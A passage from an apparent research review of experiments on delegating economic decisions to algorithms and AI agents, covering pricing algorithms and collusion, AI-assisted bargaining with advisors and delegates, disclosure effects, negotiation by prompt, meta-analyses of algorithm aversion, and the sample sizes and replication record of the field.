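Players in the model respond only to what others contributed in the previous round, so they cannot check the account near the end and add the missing units, which was the main advantage people had in the 2025 experiment. People who can do this can make up for an earlier mistake, whereas a badly configured agent may repeat its mistake until the game ends. The model also predicts that more people would delegate if they could pick a ready-made agent than if they had to program one, but in Brussels the participants who had configured their own agents were more willing to use one again.

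### Mixed groups and language models

Most groups that use agents will probably include people who don't. In the last version of the Brussels experiment, each group had three people and three agents. The researchers took the agents from successful groups in the version where participants had configured their own, and hoped they would encourage the people to cooperate. After the second round, people in successful mixed groups more often contributed 4 units than people in successful human-only groups did, but mixed groups succeeded about as often as human-only groups.

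The people also tended to underestimate the agents' contributions. They knew that their group contained agents but not which players those were. In groups that failed, 12 of the 15 people thought that humans had contributed more, but the agents had contributed very slightly more. In successful groups, 16 of the 33 people thought so, although the agents had contributed about 8 per cent more than the humans.

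As in the games with ChatGPT, people may cooperate less once they know that a partner is a machine. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which participants repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot. The researchers told participants, truthfully or falsely, which one they were playing with. The bots were better than people at getting participants to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when participants knew they were playing with a bot.

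The agents in this section's delegation experiments all followed simple rules that their principals chose or wrote. Delegating to a language model could have quite different effects. A principal who tells a model to "be fair but protect my interests" has not decided what it should do when another player contributes nothing. She may skip the careful planning that seems to make people fairer, and she has not committed to any particular response.

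Research with language models has begun to address how people respond to a machine partner. People tend to cooperate less with machines than with other people, a tendency called the "machine penalty". *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports that language-model agents overcame this penalty when they acted fairly, but not when they acted selfishly or altruistically. This suggests that a principal would do well to ask for a fair agent, but not that she would ask for one. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) still list as a research question whether delegation to AI increases or decreases cooperation, and propose studying it with both simple agents and language models.

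## Keeping a veto or handing over fully: pricing and negotiation

If participants in the collective-risk games had been able to override their agents, they could have stepped in when something went wrong. People were more willing to use a forecasting model when they could adjust its forecasts, but a forecaster's adjustments affect only her own accuracy. When a delegate sets prices or bargains, other people respond to what it does, so an override can also change how they behave.

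### Two sellers and a pricing algorithm

In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), 300 participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam acted as firms. Each market had two firms and 60 computerised customers, who each bought one unit per round if the price was at most 4 talers, the experiment's currency. The firms had no costs and simultaneously chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. The cheaper firm sold to all the customers, and firms with equal prices sold to 30 each.

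If both firms charge 4, each earns 120 talers. If one charges 3 instead, it earns 180 and its competitor earns nothing. In a single round, each firm therefore has a reason to undercut the other until the price falls to 2. But participants met the same competitor repeatedly, with a 95 per cent chance of another round after each one, so a firm that undercut its competitor had to expect a response. When the prospect of a response keeps prices high without an agreement, economists call it tacit collusion, which benefits the firms at their customers' expense.

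The algorithm had learned to collude by playing against other algorithms in simulated markets. It used Q-learning, in which a program tries actions and increasingly chooses those that earn more in the long run. By the time of the experiment, it had stopped learning and followed a fixed rule. It charged 4 in the first round and whenever both firms had charged 4 or both had charged 1 in the previous round. Otherwise, it charged 1.

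Two firms that use this algorithm start at 4 and stay there. Undercutting it lowers a firm's earnings. A firm that charges 3 earns 180 talers in that round, but the algorithm charges 1 in the next, when the firm can earn at most 30 by doing the same. Both then return to 4. The firm earns at most 210 talers over the two rounds, compared with 240 for charging 4 in both.

The researchers assigned 100 participants to each of three conditions. In the first, people set all prices themselves. In the second, they could hand over pricing to the algorithm for a whole game. In the third, they could have the algorithm recommend a price each round and were free to change it. By the definitions used here, this is advice, but the recommended price was already filled in on the screen, so it worked much like delegation with an override. Participants played five games, each against a new competitor, and those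 who could use the algorithm decided before each game whether to do so.

Participants had good information for this decision, because they had practised against the algorithm for 15 rounds and had seen the average profits that firms made in an earlier experiment.

| Participant's profit per game, in talers | Competitor uses the algorithm | Competitor does not |
|---|---|---|
| Participant uses the algorithm | 2,120 | 1,190 |
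| Participant does not | 1,577 | 1,313 |

In this market, the algorithm's value depends on what the competitor chooses. If x is the probability that the competitor uses it, a participant who trusts these figures and cares only about profit should use it when

2,120x + 1,190(1 − x) > 1,577x + 1,313(1 − x),

which is true when x is greater than about 18 per cent.

### More use with an override, but lower prices

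In every game, far more than 18 per cent of participants used the algorithm. The share ranged from 45 to 86 per cent and was always higher when participants could override it.

| Condition | Used the algorithm, first game | Used it, last game | Average market price, first game | Average market price, last game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | | | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Full delegation | 70% | 47% | 3.16 | 2.72 |
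| Recommendations with an override | 86% | 77% | 2.09 | 2.22 |

Normann and colleagues expected the algorithm to raise prices in both conditions. With full delegation, it raised them at first, but they then fell, while people without an algorithm learned to collude. By the last game, prices were highest in the market with no algorithm.

The evidence is much stronger for the condition with an override. With full delegation, prices across all five games did not differ significantly from those in the people-only condition. In the last game, they were significantly lower in the main regression, but not in a simpler test that compared the averages of groups of ten participants who had played among themselves (p = 0.11).

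The lower prices benefited customers but reduced the participants' earnings. A firm earns about 30 talers per round for every taler of the market price, so the prices in the last game imply average profits per round of about 94 talers without an algorithm, 82 with full delegation and 67 with an override. Participants used the algorithm most when they could override it, which was also the condition where they earned least.

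### Undercutting a competitor who has delegated

When both participants delegated fully, the price was 4 in every round. Both did so in only about a quarter of markets after the first game. In about half of all markets, only one participant had delegated.

The person in these mixed markets could have earned 120 talers a round by always charging 4, but only 27 per cent did. In 44 of the 127 mixed markets, the person undercut the algorithm, joined it at a price of 1, waited for it to return to 4 and undercut it again. Someone who follows this cycle perfectly earns an average of 105 talers a round and leaves the competitor with 15. In practice, participants who had delegated earned about 21 talers a round against such opponents, compared with 90 in other mixed markets.

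These experiences probably explain why fewer people delegated in later games, although participants still earned more on average by delegating. Against a competitor who had delegated, they earned 120 talers a round by delegating and 95 by setting prices themselves. Against a competitor who had not, they earned 57 and 50. But of the participants who delegated in the first game and faced a competitor who had not, 59 per cent earned less than the average in markets where neither side had delegated.

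Normann and colleagues think that participants gave up 15 talers a round to undercut the algorithm because they wanted to do better than their competitor, who could lose 105 talers as a result. They doubt that participants misunderstood the algorithm, because everyone had practised against it. But they also cite an experiment by Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko in which participants undermined cooperation with a robot too often, even though they knew its strategy and no other person stood to lose. Some of the undercutting in the pricing game may therefore have had little to do with rivalry. Participants who made 105 talers a round earned twice as much as people in markets without the algorithm, and they may not have looked for something better.

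### How an override prolonged price wars

When people could override the algorithm, both participants used it in 62 to 72 per cent of markets, but the average price in these markets was only about 2.5. If they had always followed its recommendations, the average would have been 4. If they had ignored them, prices would probably have been similar to those in the people-only condition.

The algorithm was good at ending a price war only if both participants followed its recommendations. If one participant undercuts the other, the algorithm recommends a price of 1 to both, and it recommends 4 again only after both have charged 1 in the same round. If one participant then charges 1 while the other charges 3 in the hope of restoring high prices, the algorithm recommends 1 again, which prolongs the price war.

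Participants often departed from the algorithm's recommended price. When it recommended a price of 1, they charged more in 32 to 43 per cent of cases, depending on the game. When it recommended 4, they followed the advice between 50 and 79 per cent of the time, and when they did not, they usually charged much less. After the first price war in a market, they followed the recommendation to return to 4 in only 37 per cent of cases.

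Normann and colleagues interpret this as a form of algorithm aversion, in which people accept an algorithm in general but reject its advice when following it looks costly. The experiment had no human adviser who gave the same recommendations, so it cannot show whether the source of the advice mattered. Participants may have rejected the advice because they found it hard to see why they should charge 1 in order to return to 4, especially if the competitor might ignore the same advice.

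The override also made it harder to tell whether a competitor had used the algorithm. After each game, participants estimated the probability that their competitor had done so, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. With full delegation, their average estimate was 81 per cent when the competitor had used the algorithm and 38 per cent when they had not. With an override, the estimates were 59 and 46 per cent.

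Keeping a veto over a pricing algorithm has a disadvantage that a forecaster does not face. The algorithm can support high prices because a competitor who recognises it can predict its response. A participant who keeps an override may intend never to use it, but her competitor cannot know this. Like the players whose agents committed them to contribute, she might have gained from being unable to change her mind.

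### Trading chips with an Advisor, a Coach or a Delegate

A pricing algorithm that supports collusion helps firms by harming customers. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a bargaining game in which a good trade makes both sides better off and harms nobody directly. Three players start with ten chips of each colour. Everyone values a green chip at 50 cents, but each player has private values for the other colours.

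In each of nine turns, one of the three players proposes a trade, such as four of her green chips for five red ones. The other two decide privately and simultaneously whether to accept, and if both accept, the computer randomly picks one of them to make the trade. Each player makes three proposals. Suppose the proposer and the player who accepts both value a green chip at 50 cents, but she values a red chip at 80 cents and he values it at 20 cents. She gains 2 dollars from the trade and he gains 1 dollar, for a joint surplus of 3 dollars. Players can easily miss such trades because they do not know each other's values.

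In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 online participants played three of these games in groups of three. In each game, all members of a group had access to the same kind of assistance, and the order varied between groups.

- The Advisor suggested a proposal or a response, which the participant could accept, change or ignore.
- The Coach commented on a proposal or response that the participant had already drafted.
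- The Delegate acted for the participant, who could read its reasons but not change its decision.

All three used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. On every turn, participants chose whether to use the assistance or act alone, and the other players could not see which they had chosen. The instructions deliberately did not reveal how well the AI played. Participants received $10 plus their average surplus over the three games, which came to about $4.50.

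Zhu and colleagues measured a group's surplus as a share of the most it could have gained from trading. They compared the results with those of 72 groups without AI from the study by Qian and colleagues. Those groups averaged 53.7 per cent.

| Assistance available | Proposals made with it | Participants who would choose it for another game | Change in group surplus, compared with groups without AI |
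|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 55% | 44% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 43% | 15% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 49% | 19% | +8.4 points |

The remaining 21 per cent of participants would have preferred no AI. Participants who preferred the Advisor often mentioned its effect on their performance, and many also valued keeping control. Those who preferred the Delegate mostly said it made the game easier.

Of the three kinds of assistance tested, only access to the Delegate significantly increased group surplus (p = 0.033), and the increase was no longer significant after correction for the three tests (p = 0.10). The comparison also depends on groups from an earlier study. Zhu and colleagues checked that recruitment, pay and the interface were the same, but they did not randomly assign people to play with or without AI, so the two sets of participants may have differed.

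Another reason for caution is that chance may have contributed to the high score of groups with access to the Delegate. They achieved about 62 per cent of the possible surplus, even though people made half the proposals themselves, while groups of three AI agents achieved 59.5 per cent in simulated games. If the AI helped mainly by replacing weaker human decisions, one would expect the all-agent groups to do at least as well. Zhu and colleagues call the agents' performance superhuman, but it is only 6 points above that of the human groups, and their reported uncertainties imply a gap of about 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold for significance.

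### How much did users' edits matter?

Zhu and colleagues attribute the Delegate's advantage to a "human filter". People tend to propose cautious trades, often one chip for one chip, while the AI proposed larger exchanges. Participants using the Advisor or Coach could make a good proposal more cautious before the others saw it, but those using the Delegate could not.

Participants weakened some proposals in this way. When they asked the Advisor for a proposal, they changed it 29 per cent of the time. About half of the changes made the trade smaller and just over a third made it larger. Participants who drafted a proposal themselves and received the Coach's comments changed their draft after only 30.5 per cent of the comments. When they drafted a response to someone else's offer, they kept their original decision 96 per cent of the time, even when the Coach recommended the opposite.

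But the edits were small. Participants who changed the Advisor's proposal reduced the trade by an average of 0.58 chips, while trades proposed with AI typically involved 12 or 13 chips. The surplus from accepted trades shows that these edits can explain little.

| Assistance available | Accepted trades proposed with AI | Average joint surplus | Accepted trades proposed without AI | Average joint surplus |
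|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 158 | $3.20 | 157 | $2.68 |
| Coach | 157 | $2.90 | 200 | $2.75 |
| Delegate | 160 | $3.29 | 186 | $3.11 |

Trades that participants proposed with the Advisor were nearly as good as those the Delegate proposed, and there were almost as many of them. Total surplus (the number of trades times their average surplus) differed by about 179 dollars between the Delegate and Advisor games. Only about 21 dollars of this came from proposals made with AI, and the other 158 dollars came from proposals people made on their own.

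Users' edits therefore cannot directly explain most of the Delegate's advantage over the Advisor. People also often ignored the AI altogether, but that cannot explain most of the advantage either, because they made slightly more of their own proposals with the Delegate than with the Advisor. The filter may matter more for the Coach, whose users produced weaker proposals even with its help.

Participants' own proposals may have been better in the Delegate games because of which turns they kept for themselves. Someone with a good trade in mind may have kept that turn and left the harder ones to the Delegate. Participants had less reason to do this with the Advisor, because they could see its suggestion before deciding. If so, participants in the Delegate games succeeded at the case-by-case delegation that participants in the image experiment found so difficult, but Zhu and colleagues did not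 test this explanation.

Time pressure could also explain differences between the kinds of assistance. Participants had 60 seconds to make a proposal, and the model took about 10.5 seconds on average to respond. Users of the Advisor and Coach had to read, think and sometimes edit in the remaining time, whereas the Delegate acted as soon as its answer was ready. A fairer comparison would stop the clock while the model was working.

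### Gains to people who did not delegate

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the Delegate also helped players who did not use it for proposals. In the Delegate games, these players gained an average of 21.8 per cent of the group's maximum surplus, compared with 17.9 per cent for players in the earlier groups without AI, a relative increase of 21.6 per cent. Participants who had used the Delegate gained slightly less, at 20.1 per cent.

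Such a benefit is plausible because a player can profit from a good proposal whoever makes it. But the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054, or 0.16 after correction), and the players without assistance had chosen to play without it. If better bargainers were more likely to play their turns themselves, they would have earned more anyway. Two other results count against a large benefit to others. Players who did not use the Advisor gained nothing compared with the earlier groups, although their games had about as many good trades proposed with AI. Players also earned no more when their opponents used the AI more often.

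The evidence that individuals gained from access to the Delegate is only suggestive. On average, access increased a player's surplus by 2.8 percentage points, or about 16 per cent of what players without AI earned. The p-value was 0.067 before correction and 0.20 after.

Since only 64.6 per cent of participants had used the Delegate for a proposal, Zhu and colleagues also divided the average gain by this share, which gives 4.3 points. This figure estimates the benefit to users only if non-users gained nothing from the Delegate. If non-users did benefit from other players' use, as the paper proposes, the figure also includes their gains. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it combines the effects of a player's own delegation with those of her opponents'.

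### Why people want a veto that may not help them

In both experiments, more people used the assistance when they could override it. In the pricing game, the override raised average use from 53 to 83 per cent. The difference was smaller in the chip game, where 72 per cent of participants used the Advisor for at least one proposal and 65 per cent used the Delegate. Only 62 per cent used the Coach, which left them most in charge but required the most work, so people seem to want the final say without doing everything themselves.

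Someone who plans to follow every recommendation seems to lose nothing by keeping the right to override them, and she can protect herself if the program turns out to be bad. Participants in the chip game had a particular reason to want this protection, because nobody had told them how good the AI was. Many people also value control for its own sake, so even a participant who knew that access to the Delegate would raise her surplus by 16 per cent might have found the choice hard.

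In the pricing game, the override also let a participant undercut her competitor. From the algorithm's recommendation, she could infer what he would probably charge if he was following the same algorithm, and then set a lower price. High use of an algorithm with an override therefore does not show that people trust it or intend to follow its recommendations.

People who want an override for these reasons may still use it badly. In forecasting, limits on the size of adjustments kept bad ones from doing much damage. In pricing, a participant could replace a recommended price of 4 with any other price, and one such change could start a price war. The traders' edits did less harm, but the Advisor still produced no detectable gain over playing without AI.

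Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise in which an AI's decision takes effect unless the user vetoes it within a set time. The pricing experiment gives some reason to doubt that this would be enough to preserve the benefit of delegating. The algorithm's price was already on the screen, and participants could accept it by moving on, but they still changed it often. Limiting users to a few vetoes, or to correcting obvious errors, might preserve more of the benefit, but neither experiment tested such a limit.

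Whether an override is desirable also depends on whose interests count. The participants who disrupted collusion by changing recommended prices lowered their own profits, but a competition authority would have welcomed the result. Normann and colleagues caution that algorithms that collude in simulations may not raise prices once people decide whether and how to use them.

### When the other player knows

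Participants in the chip game did not know when they were trading with an AI, which let Zhu and colleagues judge proposals on their merits. The gains might be smaller if people knew. In Godazgar and colleagues' bargaining experiment, human opponents gave worse terms to players labelled AI.

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, studied how disclosure affects both the decision to delegate and the response to delegation. In their main experiment, 2,905 online participants played five standard two-player games, including an ultimatum game, a trust game and a prisoner's dilemma. In each pair, ChatGPT could make one player's decision for her. She could not veto its choice, and both players still received the resulting money.

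In one condition, chance determined whether ChatGPT took over, while in the others the participant with support decided. That participant's partner either could respond differently to human and AI decisions or had to respond without knowing which kind it was.

Participants delegated 38 per cent of decisions to ChatGPT when their partner could respond to the delegation and 42 per cent when the delegation was hidden. The difference is small but statistically significant, and participants may have expected partners to treat an AI worse. Partners did treat ChatGPT worse, which reduced players' expected earnings by 6 per cent on average, ranging from 3 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma to 10 per cent in the ultimatum game.

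Partners seemed to object to the machine more than to the choice to use it. They behaved about as generously when someone had chosen to delegate to ChatGPT as when it had taken over by chance. In the Netspar lending experiment, by contrast, lenders lost goodwill even when they delegated to a person. Dvorak and colleagues' index of generosity combined decisions from several games, so a similar effect in one game could have gone unnoticed.

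When partners did not know whether they faced a person or ChatGPT, they behaved much as they did towards a person, even though they expected others to delegate. When they did know, the difference in how they treated the two may come partly from how the researchers collected decisions. Partners had to enter one decision for a human and another for an AI, and may have taken this as a hint that the two should differ. Those who did not know whom they faced entered only one decision, so they got no such hint.

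Dvorak and colleagues also let some participants personalise the AI. Before the games, these participants answered seven either-or questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and ChatGPT's decisions reflected their answers. They delegated 39 per cent of decisions, compared with 40 per cent for participants who could not personalise the AI. Telling a delegate about oneself does not seem to substitute for a veto, at least when the information is this crude. In Gubaydullina and colleagues' experiment, influence over a forecasting algorithm's input did not seem to substitute for one either.

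### Controlling an agent through its instructions

Someone who writes detailed instructions for a language model has much more influence before it acts than the participants who answered those seven questions had. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked each participant to write one set of instructions for an agent buying a used car and another for an agent selling one. The agents then negotiated with other participants' agents over several rounds.

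The seller could get 18,000 dollars elsewhere and the buyer could get a similar car for 22,000, so an agreement gave them 4,000 dollars to divide. If they failed to agree, neither gained anything. A participant's bonus was her agents' average gain across the two roles, divided by 1,000. Agents that always split the 4,000 dollars evenly would earn her 2 dollars. Participants could simulate negotiations as often as they liked before submitting their instructions, but they could not intervene afterwards.

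Outcomes varied at least as much as they did when people negotiated for themselves, even though everyone had the same goal and used the same technology. Each agent negotiated with many others, and some people's agents did consistently better. In a presentation of the work, Imas reported that participants' personal characteristics explained about 17 per cent of the variation in outcomes, although the agents had no information about those characteristics. Embeddings, which are numerical representations of text, explained 63 per cent. Using better models made little difference.

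Imas and colleagues define "machine fluency" as the ability to tell an agent effectively what one wants. In this negotiation, it mostly affects how the money is divided. Once two agents agree, every extra dollar for one participant is a dollar less for the other, so better instructions can increase the total only by preventing failed negotiations. Even if everyone became more fluent, the average bonus could not exceed 2 dollars.

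People may also misjudge which instructions will work. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes an international competition, inspired by Robert Axelrod's 1980s tournaments on cooperation, in which participants wrote and refined prompts for negotiating agents. According to MIT Sloan, many assumed that a ruthless agent would do best, but cold or ruthless agents tended to perform worse. The participants had no veto, so they had to find out during testing whether their agent would drive the other side away. With a veto, they might have noticed this during a negotiation.

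An agent can also find out what its principal wants by asking. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents based on the company's language model Claude traded real goods for 69 of its employees, who each had a budget of 100 dollars. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The employees did not have to write a prompt from scratch, which may reduce the advantage of people who are good at it. But they still had to anticipate what their agent would need to know. They also had to decide what each item was worth to them, whereas the car traders only had to maximise a sum of money.

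## How many experiments there are and how well they hold up

Only two experiments, one on pricing and one on trading chips, have tested how a veto works when other people can respond. Most other questions about delegation have been studied with similarly few designs, even though there is a lot of research on how people deal with machines.

Chugunova and Sele cover 138 experiments in the 2022 version of their review, 20 more than in the 2020 working paper. The number is only a rough guide to the size of the field. For the working paper, they found studies mainly by following references and searching journals by hand, included experiments without payment, and said that their list was by no means exhaustive. The list also includes many experiments on topics other than delegation, such as people's reactions to sobbing robots and to sales calls from chatbots.

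### Many experiments on assistance, few on delegation

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. To combine results from different tasks, they measured differences between averages in standard deviations (Hedges' g). People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent interval −0.39 to −0.07). The first figure may be too high, because they found signs that studies in which AI helped people were more likely to be published.

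The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance (g = −0.54), and when the person was better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). For example, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy and an AI with 73 per cent, but people who saw the AI's predictions reached only 69 per cent. When classifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

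These results are mostly about advice, because in more than 95 per cent of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments divided a task in advance between the person and the AI. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the combination could have been clearly worse or much better. The researchers chose how to divide the task, so these experiments cannot show whether anyone would choose to delegate.

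The count of three leaves out some delegation experiments, because Vaccaro and colleagues included only studies that measured how well the person, the AI and the combination performed. Experiments on which charity receives a donation, or on whom people ask to lie, have no such measure. No one appears to have published a count of experiments in which participants could hand over a decision. Irlenbusch's June 2026 survey, the most recent overview, is selective and includes no average effect.

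### What the meta-analyses of aversion and appreciation measure

Other meta-analyses compare how people respond to AI and to humans, the comparison that the strict definition of algorithm aversion requires. In *Not All AI Is Created Equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effect sizes from two decades of consumer experiments with 76,142 participants. They estimate an average effect of d = −0.21, or 0.21 standard deviations in favour of humans. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who dealt with a human would respond more favourably than one who dealt with an AI about 56 per cent of the time. The effect was smaller in studies that more closely resembled real use, and Zehnle and colleagues argue that resistance is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

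An average effect near zero can result from opposite preferences that cancel out. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pools 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for a personalised decision (d = 0.27). Otherwise, they preferred humans (d = −0.50).

Even this sorting leaves most of the variation unexplained. When the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* excludes eight outliers, differences between studies that chance cannot explain still account for 91 per cent of the variation in results among studies where theory predicts a preference for AI. The 80 per cent prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new study of the same kind would probably fall, runs from −0.14 to 0.67, or from slight aversion to strong appreciation. Restricting the analysis to better-conducted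 studies hardly changes this. Studies score higher on quality for preregistration and attention checks, among other things, but the score does not depend on whether participants had money at stake.

These studies also measure very different things. The articles in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* include Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 forecasting experiments and Logg and colleagues' work on advice, but also studies of how credible readers find computer-written news and how hotel guests respond to robots. Preferences for AI were stronger in attitudes than in behaviour. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, a summary of another meta-analysis, describes a similar gap. People generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but had no clear preference when they only evaluated it. In Hüholt and Szech's donation experiment,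 by contrast, the AI's lead was larger when the donation was real. Opinions about AI therefore can't be used as a substitute for paid decisions to use it, because the two can differ in either direction.

*From Tools to Agents* comes closer to distinguishing advice from delegation. Its 287 effect sizes, from more than 119,000 people, concern acceptance of AI both as a tool and as an agent that can make decisions. But accepting such an agent is different from paying, or giving up money, to keep a decision from it.

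### The main delegation experiments compared

In every experiment below, real money was at stake for the participants or for other people, and participants had a program that could act for them. "Self" means the researchers compared the program with the participant's own decision, and "person" means they compared it with a human delegate.

| Experiment and main result | Participants | Program | Compared with | Choice to delegate | What depended on it |
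|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, 2015: less use after seeing errors | 2,367, laboratory and online | Statistical model | Self, person | Once | Up to $10 in the first study |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, 2016: more use if adjustable | 1,922 in the three main experiments | Statistical model | Self | Once or twice | Pay for accuracy |
| Filiz and colleagues: use rose with feedback | 143 students, Germany | Forecasting rule | Self | 40 times | €0.50 per forecast |
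| Germann and Merkle: no general dislike of the algorithm | 102 investors, Germany | Investment rule | Person | 10 times | About €19 per block |
| Holzmeister and colleagues: algorithm chosen most | Finance professionals and Swedish public | Investment algorithm | Self, person | Yes | The client's investment |
| Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025: both agents underused | Laboratory participants | AI agent | Self, person | For each agent | The participant's pay |
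| Gaudeul and Giannetti: about a third adopted | 409, mostly students, Italy | Trading rule | Self | Once, after two weeks | One week's portfolio |
| Fügener and colleagues: poor choice of images | 449 and 453, online | Image classifier | Self | Per image | 5 cents per image |
| Dargnies and colleagues: feedback raised use | 754 managers, online | Hiring formula | Self | Once | £2 |
| Hüholt and Szech: AI chosen over a person | 800 in Germany; about 4,840 in Germany and the US | Neural network | Self, person | Once | A $5 or $7 donation |
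| Feier and colleagues: milder judgement after machine failure | 149, Germany | Puzzle-solving program | Self, person | Once | A third person's pay |
| Köbis and colleagues: more cheating with vague interfaces | 597, 801 and 390 in the die-roll studies | Simple programs, GPT-4 | Self, person | In one study | Up to 25 cents from lying |
| Fernández Domingos and colleagues: agent groups seemed to do better | 138, Belgium | Simple rules | Self | None, all used agents | 40 units each |
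| Terrucha and colleagues, 2025: agent groups did worse or no better | 460, online | Simple rules | Self | None, assigned | 40 units each |
| De Melo and colleagues, 2018: fairer offers | 197 and 198, online | Programmed agent | Self | None, assigned | 20 lottery tickets |
| Normann and colleagues: override raised use, lowered prices | 300, Germany | Trained pricing algorithm | Self | 5 times | Profit in the game |
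| Zhu and colleagues: Advisor preferred to Delegate | 243, online | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Self | Every turn | About $4.50 |
| Dvorak and colleagues: less delegation when visible | 2,905, online | ChatGPT | Self | Per decision | Payoffs in five games |

Only seven of the 18 experiments included a person as the delegate, so the other eleven cannot show whether replacing the program with a person would have changed the results. In three experiments, participants who used an agent had no choice about it, so these experiments provide evidence about the effects of delegation but not about who would choose to delegate.

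Many samples are small for the questions researchers ask of them. If half of participants delegate in one version of an experiment and 60 per cent in another, a researcher needs about 385 people per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Hüholt and Szech's student experiment had 400 per version, but Feier and colleagues had 149 participants in total. With 90 people per version, a researcher can reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. When a small experiment does find a significant effect, the estimate is likely to be too large, because a smaller one would not have reached significance.

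The number of participants can also overstate the evidence in games where people influence each other. If participants interact in groups of m and their results within a group have a correlation of ρ, then n participants provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent people. Normann and colleagues had 100 participants per condition, who played among themselves in groups of ten. With an illustrative correlation of 0.2, they would be worth about 36 independent people.

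Germany accounts for five of the samples, and all the countries named in the table are in Europe or North America. This could affect the results, since *AI aversion or appreciation?* finds stronger aversion in countries with high levels of education and internet use. Several experiments used students, and many others used online workers, who are used to following instructions on a screen for small payments. Hüholt and Szech instead used representative samples, in which the AI's lead over the human delegate was about as large as among students.

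The choice of algorithm introduces another bias. In most of the experiments where a decision could be right or wrong, the program was better than the average participant, so the experiments could detect underuse of good programs but hardly any overuse of bad ones. Irlenbusch describes experiments by Chevrier and colleagues in which participants received deficient advice. They were more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a person, and earned less as a result. If more delegation experiments used poor programs, researchers might have written as much about people trusting algorithms too readily as about people avoiding them.

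The programs also differ in how closely they resemble systems people use outside the experiments. Alekseev and Strobel (2026), in *A taxonomy of AI experiments*, distinguish experiments in which AI is only a label, those with a program built for the study, those that bring an existing system into a controlled setting, and those that study an existing system where people normally use it. Most of the experiments in the table used a program built for the study, which gave the researchers tight control over what it did but made the experiments less realistic. Fügener, Zhu, Dvorak and their colleagues used existing systems, as did Köbis and colleagues in their later studies. None of the 18 observed people using a system in its usual setting.

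Alekseev and Strobel cite Chugunova and Sele's point that the details of a program often matter less to participants than the mere idea of dealing with a machine. This is a reason to keep taking experiments with simple rules seriously, except where the results depend on what the program actually does, such as whether it carries out a dishonest request.

Deception is a limited problem in these experiments, although de Melo and colleagues had a script play the other person. Preregistration has become more common in recent work. Köbis and colleagues preregistered all their studies with human participants, and Antoniou and Biswas and colleagues also preregistered their experiments.

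### What other researchers have replicated

The benefit of letting people adjust a forecast has held up best. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested it in a preregistered experiment with 280 online participants. The experiment was a conceptual replication of Dietvorst and colleagues' 2016 experiments, with the same logic but a different task. Participants used the weather, the time and the type of day to predict how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, and could earn a bonus of up to 5 pounds. They knew that a model's predictions were off by 80 bicycles on average.

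Some participants could use the model only if they accepted its predictions unchanged, and others could adjust each one by up to 50 bicycles. The second group was significantly more likely to choose the model. A third group could change the predictions freely and did not have to choose whether to use the model. Half the participants also saw graphs of how each feature affected the prediction, but the graphs raised use of the model only slightly, and the increase was not significant. With about 90 people on each side of the comparison, the margin of error is around 15 percentage points, so the graphs may have had a moderate effect that went undetected.

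Bohlen and colleagues also found that 68 participants beat the model, and 67 of them had seen its predictions. Some adjustments therefore improved on the model, so it would be a mistake to count every change to a prediction as aversion.

Gubaydullina and colleagues had already replicated the benefit of adjustment in a different laboratory. The evidence that people respond more harshly to an algorithm's errors is more mixed. Berger and colleagues found this effect with advice, but the Mannheim experiment did not clearly find it with investments. Irlenbusch also cites work by Chevrier and colleagues in which people chose a forecaster based on expected payoffs rather than the number or size of errors.

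Other findings have mostly been repeated by the people who first reported them. Köbis and colleagues obtained nearly the same ranking of interfaces in two studies, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance, but the studies do not test whether another team would find it with different wording and a different task. When Terrucha and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the Brussels experiment, ran the collective-risk dilemma again, agents no longer helped groups succeed, but the design had changed too much for this to count as a failed replication.

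### Stakes, commitments and familiarity

Researchers have only partly tested whether people behave differently when more is at stake, whether they believe that a machine will keep to its commitments, and how their behaviour changes as machines become familiar. All three questions matter for applying these results to more powerful AI agents.

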